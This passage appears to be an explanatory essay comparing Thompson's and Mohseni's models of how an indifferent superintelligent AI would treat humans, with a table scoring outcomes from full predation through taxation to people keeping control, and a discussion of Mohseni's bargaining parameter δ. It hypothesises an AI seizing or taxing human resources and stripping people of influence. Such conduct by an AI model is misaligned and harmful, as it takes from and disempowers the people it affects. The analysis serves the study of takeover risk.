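Thompson and Mohseni both start from a powerful AI that may not care about humans, but Thompson expects people to avoid catastrophe and Mohseni expects them to end up worse off. Much of this disagreement comes from their different standards. Thompson considers catastrophe avoided if the AI doesn't take everything it can, while Mohseni's standard is whether humans are better off than they were before AI. Kulveit and colleagues also want people to keep some influence.

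The table applies these standards to humans who had 100 units before AI.

| Outcome | Avoids full predation (Thompson) | Better off than before AI (Mohseni) | People keep influence (Kulveit and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ASI takes everything | no | no | no |
| The ASI taxes people and leaves them 40 units | yes | no | no |
| People receive 150 units but decide nothing | yes | yes | no |
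| People have 150 units and control their institutions | yes | yes | yes |

The second row is consistent with both models. Thompson acknowledges that human welfare gets worse at each step of the argument, from enforceable law to rival ASIs to a single ruler. Even slavery can count as avoiding the worst outcome. In Mohseni's model, an AI with strong bargaining power also pays people just enough to keep them working, so the two accounts agree more closely than their conclusions suggest.

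Thompson and Mohseni differ over how long human work will remain valuable. Thompson's patient ASI leaves people something because it wants what they will produce next year. In Mohseni's terms, that ASI is not yet fully independent of humans. Once machines could profitably replace people, Thompson's model would support the same warning as Mohseni's.

In Mohseni's model, if an indifferent AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear, no deal benefits both sides, and humans get their disagreement payoff, which is their old payoff reduced by a fraction δ. They keep 80 percent of it if δ is 0.2 and nothing if δ is 1, so the result is not a prediction of extinction. Mohseni assumes that δ rises with the AI's capability but doesn't derive how far. That depends on whether the AI wants the resources people live on and whether anything stops it from taking them.
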